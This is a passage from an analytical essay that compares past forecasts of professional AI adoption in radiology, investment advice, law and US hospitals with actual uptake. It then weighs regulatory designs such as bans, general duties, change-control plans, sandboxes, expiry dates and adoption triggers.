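The saving had not appeared by 2025. The census found that nearly three-quarters of departments with AI for interpreting images saw no change in workload. It also found that radiologists spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, which alone would reduce the estimate for the same workforce to about 400. The review's estimate depended on the technology maturing and spreading throughout the NHS, so the forecast has not yet failed. But a hospital that cut posts in 2019 because it expected the saving would have made a mistake.

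A later NHS programme gives a cleaner test because it had a planned start date. In July 2023 NHS England announced £21 million for AI that helps to read chest scans in 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that the organisers expected the first trusts to use it in December 2023, but the first started in May 2024. By June 2025, a year and a half after the first trusts were due to start, only 43 of the 66 were using it.

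The programme had largely removed the usual obstacles of capability, permission and payment. Products existed, suppliers had to show that they met regulatory requirements before they could bid, and the government had paid. Most of the delay came from administrative work. Losing bidders questioned decisions and in some cases threatened or brought legal challenges, some trusts insisted on their own contracts, and local computer systems differed. The busy staff the tools were meant to help also had to find time to install them and learn to use them. The evaluation may understate the problems, because it covered ten of the twelve regional networks and one of the other two was facing extensive difficulties.

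### Automated investment advice

In 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney forecast that robo-advisers would manage about $2.2 trillion in the US by 2020. In 2016 BI Intelligence, the research arm of the website Business Insider, forecast that they would manage about $8 trillion worldwide by 2020, or a tenth of all managed assets.

At the end of 2020 Vanguard's service, the largest in the US, held roughly $200 billion. Charles Schwab's held a little over $50 billion, and Betterment and Wealthfront, the best-known independent firms, held about $50 billion between them. Together the four had about one-seventh of what Kearney expected. Counts that include more services and more countries come closer to $1 trillion, still less than half of Kearney's figure for the US alone.

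Vanguard's service combined software with human advisers, and BI Intelligence counted any product with an element of automation. Even with this broad definition, BI Intelligence's forecast was too high.

Earning enough from each customer was a bigger problem for robo-advisers than capability or permission. Choosing a mix of funds and rebalancing it is simple for software, and firms could register as advisers under existing law. But at a typical fee of 0.25% a year, a customer with $20,000 brings in $50 a year, so a firm that spends $300 on advertising to win that customer needs six years to recover the money. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs both gave up their mass-market robo-advisers in 2024. Habit probably mattered as well, since people with large savings often already had an adviser, and moving money takes some effort.

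Financial firms have adopted AI for their own work much faster. In a survey of 118 firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, 75% already used AI, but only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Although the sample was small and the result is now two years old, it shows how wrong a forecast can be if it treats using AI as the same thing as letting AI make decisions.

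### Susskind and the lawyers

In *The Future of Law* (1996), the British legal scholar Richard Susskind predicted that lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by email. He also expected legal service to shift, over about twenty years, from individual advice towards online information.

Susskind was right about email. He has often recalled that officials at the Law Society of England and Wales thought he should not be allowed to speak in public because he was bringing the profession into disrepute. But the American Bar Association accepted ordinary email for most client communications only three years after the book came out.

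Online legal services have spread more slowly. By 2016 people could buy wills and company documents online, but someone with a serious dispute still generally needed a lawyer's individual advice. England opened online divorce applications to the public only in 2018. In *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), with three years of his original forecast left, Susskind expected the most radical changes over the next two decades. That was about as far ahead as he had forecast in 1996, and Japan's cancer forecasts were pushed back in much the same way.

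Broad bans on unlicensed legal practice explain some of the delay in the American states that have them, as the makers of Quicken Family Lawyer discovered in Texas. Legal restrictions explain less in England, where anyone may give general legal advice. The way firms charge seems more important there. A firm that charges by the hour earns little from answering a question once and selling the answer to thousands of people, so established firms had little reason to build such services.

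### Where adoption came early

US hospitals adopted generative AI faster than researchers had forecast. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. They expected half of hospitals to be using it by the end of 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, reported that the share had reached 77%.

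The forecast error may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 paper's title refers to AI that is integrated with electronic health records, and the 77% includes AI that is not. In 2025, 61% of hospitals had integrated AI. If the earlier survey counted only that kind, adoption was about five percentage points above the 56% implied by hospitals' own plans, which would make those plans a good forecast by the standards of this field.

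Much of the growth came from software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which 73% of hospitals used. Fewer hospitals, 55%, used AI to help interpret medical images, which developers have worked on for much longer. Note-taking software has the advantages that it saves time for the doctor who uses it, relies less on the hospital's structured data, and lets the doctor correct and sign the note.

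The hospital figures are an imperfect measure of use by doctors because one person answered for each hospital, 55% of hospitals replied, and a hospital can count as a user even if few of its doctors have the tool. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which polled doctors directly in January and February 2026, only 28% used AI for documentation such as billing codes, charts and visit notes, although many of those doctors worked outside hospitals.

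The widely quoted figure that 81% of US doctors use AI comes from the same survey. It combines the 72% who said they used at least one application with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The 72% is still almost double the 2023 figure of 38%. Participation was voluntary, so doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. The most common use was summarising medical research, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Use of AI to help with diagnosis rose more slowly, from 12% to 17%.

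Lawyers also took up chatbots quickly, but survey estimates of how many use them differ. The American Bar Association's annual technology survey found that lawyers' use of AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Clio, which sells software to law firms, reported a rise from 19% to 79% over the same period. Clio also surveyed other legal staff, and its respondents may be keener on technology than most lawyers. The 96% reported for summer 2026 covers law students working at firms, who probably use AI more than the partners who supervise them.

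### Is capability early and adoption late?

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Main reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and clients communicate mainly by email | 1996 | No fixed date | Right | None |
| Online information replaces much individual legal advice | 1996 | About 2016 | Late | Payment, habit and, in some US states, permission |
| $2.2 trillion under US robo-advisers | 2015 | 2020 | Far short | Payment, habit |
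| AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | Late in practice | Capability, payment |
| Telemedicine is routine in the NHS | 2019 | 2029 | Early | Pandemic changed habit and rules |
| Chest AI starts in NHS trusts | 2023 | December 2023 | Late | Contracts, computer systems, staff time |
| Half of US hospitals use generative AI | 2025 | End of 2025 | Early, perhaps only slightly | Note-taking spread quickly |

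Adoption came later than forecast in four of these seven cases, but that is not a reliable rate, because forecasts often become famous when they fail. In three of the four, the tool was expected to replace a professional's judgement or a service that clients already bought. The fourth, the chest AI, was meant only to help radiologists. The forecasts that came true on time or early were about tools that left the professional in charge.

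AI passed standard tests sooner than experts expected, but Hinton was too optimistic about AI reading scans. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a radiologist may need to know about an old operation or ring the referring doctor to interpret a scan. A profession should therefore expect test results to improve quickly without assuming that the same system will soon be able to do the whole job.

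### Use that institutions don't see

A regulator can anticipate a hospital's use of a chest-scan tool months or years ahead, because the hospital has to buy the tool, connect it to its systems and train staff, but a lawyer or doctor can start using a chatbot on a phone right away. In a 2025 survey by AffiniPay, a payments company for law firms, 31% of legal professionals said they personally used generative AI at work, while 21% said their firm had adopted it. AffiniPay surveyed its own customers and contacts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but one would expect such a gap when a tool needs no installation.

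Rules that take effect when an institution buys or approves a tool miss professionals who use one on their own. The lawyers in *Mata* cited invented cases in a filing a few months after ChatGPT's release, without any firm-wide purchase of the tool. Lawyers' existing duties applied, but the American Bar Association did not issue its opinion on generative AI until twenty months after the release. Guidance would have come even later if the profession had waited for firms to report adoption.

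The risks also differ. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool can require the supplier to protect patients' records and can check the drafts for errors. If a doctor pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account, the hospital has no contract with the supplier and may never find out. In the AMA survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patient privacy with AI tools that their institution did not provide, compared with 42% for tools that it did. The survey's figures on use don't separate the two kinds of tool, so they don't measure how much AI-assisted care takes place outside any institution's control.

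A medical board could anonymously survey doctors about which AI tools they used in the past week and who supplied them. Hospitals would know little about doctors' use of personal accounts. Anonymity matters because a doctor who has broken a hospital's policy is unlikely to say so under their own name.

Patients' use of AI is even harder to control through professional rules. In the same survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. A board that forbids doctors to use a chatbot for diagnosis does not affect patients who have already consulted one. If it forbids doctors to use any AI while hospitals are still negotiating contracts for approved tools, some doctors will probably keep using AI through their own accounts and become less willing to admit it.

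## Kinds of rule that survive a wrong forecast

Some forecasts of when professionals will use AI have been too early and others too late, so a board that relies on one should ask how its rule will work if the forecast is wrong. The capability may arrive before the rule is ready, years after it, or never. It may also arrive in a form the drafters didn't expect, as electronic newspapers did.

| Kind of rule | If the capability comes early | If it comes late or never | If it comes in another form |
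|---|---|---|---|
| Named ban | Already in force | Does little harm, but may block useful tools | Often misses it |
| General duty | Already in force, but only for licensed people | Costs nothing | Usually covers it |
| Prior approval | Keeps the tool off the market until someone tests it | Costs little | Needs a new application, or doesn't apply |
| Sandbox | Lets a few firms start under supervision | Ties up staff | Officials can write a new agreement |
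| Expiry date | May fall too late to help | Ends the rule, or officials renew it out of habit | Gives a chance to rewrite the rule |
| Trigger | Works if the rule takes less time to make than the tool takes to spread | Never fires | May count the wrong thing |
| Standby rule | Saves drafting time | Costs only the drafting | Needs redrafting |

### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

A legislator introduced the Illinois bill on 28 January 2025, and it became law on 1 August (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if they record or transcribe the session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations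 with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. They must review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

The requirement that a licensed person conduct therapy should hold up even if forecasts about AI are wrong, because it regulates the task rather than the tool. The list of forbidden uses is less likely to hold up. The ban on detecting mental states has no exception for tools whose output a therapist reviews, so it would seem to prohibit software that reads a transcript and warns the therapist that a client sounds suicidal, however accurate the software is.

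If such a tool proves useful, the legislature will have to amend the Act, which has no expiry date, review clause or waiver procedure. Repeal may take longer than the six months it took to pass the ban. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement of the law's aims that includes protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. The safety concerns may still be right, but some people would have a financial reason to defend the ban even after the evidence had changed.

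The Act may also not cover the most common form of AI therapy. It exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and a general chatbot that comforts people arguably fits that description. A company could stop calling its product a therapist and keep selling it. The Act's definition of "licensed professional" also excludes physicians, so its list of forbidden uses does not, on its face, apply to psychiatrists.

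### Duties that name no technology

Lawyers' duty to check their filings applied to those drafted with ChatGPT as soon as it was released, and would have added no burden if it had never been released. A general duty can also adjust without an amendment. Under the American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so lawyers can check less as tools become more reliable.

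A professional duty binds only licensed people, and boards usually enforce it only after something has gone wrong. Duties are therefore a good first response to AI that assists professionals, but not to AI that replaces them. Because duties are vague, they can also lead to bad early bans, as when South Carolina's ethics committee interpreted the duty of confidentiality as a reason to avoid email.

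### Approval that allows for updates

Prior approval works well when a tool arrives earlier than forecast, because nobody may sell it until a regulator has seen the evidence, but it works less well when the tool keeps changing. The maker of an approved medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a significant change, so many makers sell software that stays the same.

The FDA can now approve some changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that the maker submits with its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the plan should describe each intended change, set out the tests the new version must pass, and assess the benefits and risks. The maker can release an update that follows the plan without applying again. A significant change outside the plan will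 probably need a new application, and a maker that departs from the plan risks seizure of the device.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used to train it, and compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients.

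A plan like this leaves much of the forecasting to the maker, who knows better than the regulator what it intends to change next year. But Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI. One author works for Philips, a device maker that might gain from looser rules, but the limit follows from how the plans work.

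Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers found 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA between 2023 and 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had an approved plan. This is weak evidence that the plans don't work, because the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024 and some makers may not have intended to update their devices, but a regulator can't assume that makers will adopt the plans voluntarily.

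A state could require a similar plan in a sandbox agreement. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which relaxes doctors' checks in phases, does not provide for retesting after an update. The state could make the company run each new version on the renewals that doctors had already judged, and hold back any version that approved a renewal both doctors had refused.

### What sandboxes have produced

The Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. Most are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from the sandbox for financial start-ups that the FCA set up in 2015. Firms test a product on a limited number of customers for about six months, with help from an FCA case officer. Between 2016 and 2019, 375 firms applied and the FCA accepted 118, in five groups.

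*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered a regulatory sandbox with firms that would enter later. Entry was followed by a 15% increase in the capital a firm raised over two years, or about $700,000. When the researchers checked, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of similar firms that never took part.

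Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and found weaker evidence that the sandbox helped firms. They matched each sandbox firm with a similar start-up outside. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but their lead was no larger after entry than before, which suggests that the FCA had picked firms that were already doing well. The comparison used only 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

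Sandboxes might favour the firms inside them because, as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge, investors may treat acceptance as a stamp of approval. But Hellmann and colleagues found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and existing ones raised more money. The FCA's decisions may have shown outsiders what it would allow. It may also have chosen firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

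These studies measure what sandboxes do for companies. A medical board would care more about whether customers were better off and whether the regulator learned anything. Allen (2025) makes this criticism in *Regulatory Sandboxes* and doubts that regulators learn much. Firms that already comply with the rules, or claim the rules don't cover them, have no reason to apply, so a regulator sees only part of the market. Officials who have chosen a firm may also start to want it to succeed.

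Allen cites a 2019 report in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. The report also found that regulators could answer most of their questions without a live test. Cross-border sandboxes have done worse. An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for joint testing in 2020, and only two firms reached a live test.

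Temporary permission can also outlast the sandbox. Allen reports that Canadian securities regulators kept supervising crypto trading platforms under special terms long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. Allen has criticised sandboxes for years, and part of the article relies on weaknesses of generative AI that newer systems have reduced, but the Canadian example doesn't depend on that part. Utah could face the same problem, because a refill service with many patients would be hard to end.

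Utah has a separate sandbox where businesses can offer legal services that would otherwise break the rules on unlicensed practice. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* reports 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services up to January 2024. Nine involved a defined harm to the customer, or about one in 8,400 services. IAALS, a legal reform institute, designed the model on which Utah based the sandbox, so it is not neutral. Complaints also undercount harm, since a customer may not notice that a will was badly drafted.

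The founders of this sandbox wanted to encourage legal technology, but the technology was late. By June 2025, no participant was running highly innovative software without a lawyer's oversight, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025). The sandbox did little harm, but the state couldn't learn anything from it about AI that practises law alone.

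Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025), in *Legal Innovation After Reform*, report that Utah cut participation in its programme from 39 businesses to 11 after 2022, while Arizona's programme for new types of law firm grew from 19 to 136. Utah deliberately tightened entry, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many businesses wanted to join.

### Whether expiry dates lead to review

The pilot phase of Utah's legal sandbox is due to end in 2027. IAALS has collected data on the sandbox from early on and has already published interim findings. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2026) includes an analysis of its social return. Whoever decides the sandbox's future will therefore have an evaluation to review, unlike the officials who extended the federal telemedicine waiver four times.

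Start dates slip in the same way. Freyer and colleagues note that in July 2026 EU legislators postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices until August 2028. When people aren't ready for a start date, moving it is easier than settling what the rule should be.

These examples are too few to show how often an expiry date produces a real review, but they suggest that expiry dates work better when paired with an evaluation. Illinois could have made its licensing requirement permanent and let its list of forbidden uses lapse after three years unless the state published evidence for keeping it. Someone other than the law's designers should do the evaluation.

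An expiry date also relies on a forecast. A three-year limit works only if three years is long enough to learn something and too short for clinics to come to depend on the tool. A trigger avoids guessing the date by tying the decision to something people can measure.

### When work on a rule must start

Suppose a medical board wants a rule in force by the time 20% of doctors use a tool, use doubles every eight months, and the rule takes 24 months to make. Use will double three times while the board works, so the board must start when the share is 20% ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2, or 2.5%. More generally:

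starting share = S × 2^(−L/d)

S is the share at which the rule must be in force, L is the number of months needed to make the rule, and d is the number of months use takes to double. If the board has already drafted the rule and needs only eight months to adopt it, the board can wait until use reaches 10%.

The table keeps S at 20% and d at eight months, and takes some values of L from real cases.

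| Months needed | Example | Share at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Illinois therapy ban, from bill to law | 12% |
| 8 | Board with a finished draft | 10% |
| 24 | Board starting from nothing | 2.5% |
| 28 | Federal evidence rule, from publication to earliest effect | 1.8% |
| 68 | FDA guidance on planned updates, from discussion paper to final text | 0.06% |

A regulator as slow as the FDA would have to start work on a rule when only about one doctor in 1,800 used the tool, and no ordinary survey could detect use that rare. A slow regulator can't wait for adoption to trigger action, so it needs a general duty or a prior-approval requirement already in place.

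Eight months is a realistic doubling time. The American Bar Association's survey found that lawyers' use of AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, doubling about every 8.3 months. At that rate, use passed 20% about seven months after the 2023 survey, so a bar that needed two years to write a rule would have had to start before ChatGPT came out to finish by then.

Growth is seldom so regular. If the board starts work when use is at 2.5% and use doubles every four months, use reaches 20% in a year and the rule arrives a year late. If use doubles every 16 months, the rule arrives two years early, when only 7% of doctors use the tool. The board can keep a rule from taking effect too early by starting work at 2.5% but letting the finished rule bind only at 20%. If the rule is late, the board can do little except adopt a temporary one while it finishes.

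Use sometimes grows suddenly. The share of Medicare patients who received addiction care remotely rose from 0.6% before the pandemic to 19.6% during it, and no trigger based on use would have given two years' warning of that increase.

An average can also hide differences in adoption between groups. In the Census Bureau survey of US firms, 18% of all firms used AI, but 50% to 60% of very large firms in finance and professional services did. A rule triggered when 20% of all firms use AI would not yet have taken effect, although most large banks might already be using it. A profession could have the rule take effect when any one specialty, state or size of firm reaches the threshold.

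### Who counts, and what they count

A licensing board could ask about AI when members renew their licences. That would reach everyone cheaply, but doctors who use a forbidden chatbot would be unlikely to tell the body that can discipline them. Billing records are more precise, but they miss tools that nobody bills for. Suppliers have the most detailed data, but they also have a financial interest in the result. An anonymous survey by a university or statistics office is probably the best main source, and the board could check its results against the other sources.

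Surveys are also imprecise when few people use a tool. If 25 of 1,000 randomly chosen doctors use it, the true share is probably between 1.7% and 3.7%, which is four or five months' growth in either direction. At 10% the uncertainty is only about two months, so a board that has already finished its draft can also act on a more reliable number. If the board surveys once a year, it may learn up to a year late that use has passed the threshold. It should add that year to L, which lowers the starting share from 2.5% to 0.9%.

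People will try to influence the count of users if a lot depends on it. A company has a reason to give away trial accounts and call every account a user if heavy use loosens a rule, or to relabel its diagnostic tool as documentation software if heavy use tightens it. Professional associations can also choose a definition of use that makes a threat to their members look near or distant. The board should therefore fix the question, the sample and the survey date before it knows the results, and define use by the task. For example, it could ask whether a doctor relied on AI to choose a treatment in the past week.

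Even an accurate count may measure the wrong thing. In the American Medical Association's surveys, doctors' use of AI to summarise research grew much faster than their use of it in diagnosis, so a rule triggered by any use of AI would take effect because more doctors were using it for summaries.

The share of professionals who use a tool is a poor measure of its danger, since one telehealth company can arrange prescriptions for 40 million stimulant pills while most doctors prescribe as before. It is a better measure of how hard the tool would be to withdraw. A board worried about rare, serious harm needs a separate trigger based on incidents, such as two confirmed injuries from the same cause, and needs to require clinics to report them. That trigger can take effect only after someone has been hurt, but it can do so before the tool is widely used.

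### Keeping a draft ready

A finished draft saves little time if the remaining procedure is long, as with the federal deepfake rule. To cut the process from 24 months to eight, a board would have to complete public comment on the draft in advance, leaving only the final vote. Congress had waived public comment for the emergency exception to its remote-prescribing law, which helps explain how the DEA could use the exception within two months of the Covid-19 declaration.

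Drafts also go out of date. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on planned updates took its definition of AI from a presidential order that the next president revoked the following month. The agency issued a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), that August. People had reason to notice the outdated text because the FDA was already using it, but an unused draft can be out of date for years before anyone reads it again.

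A board could test its draft once a year against real incidents. A draft on AI prescribing, for instance, should cover the last ten reported errors, including any from software that didn't exist when the draft was written. If two of the ten fall outside the draft, the board can rewrite it before anyone needs it. The board should also check whether the draft would have forbidden anything that went well. Incident reports won't show this, so the board would have to ask clinics what they have stopped doing or never tried.
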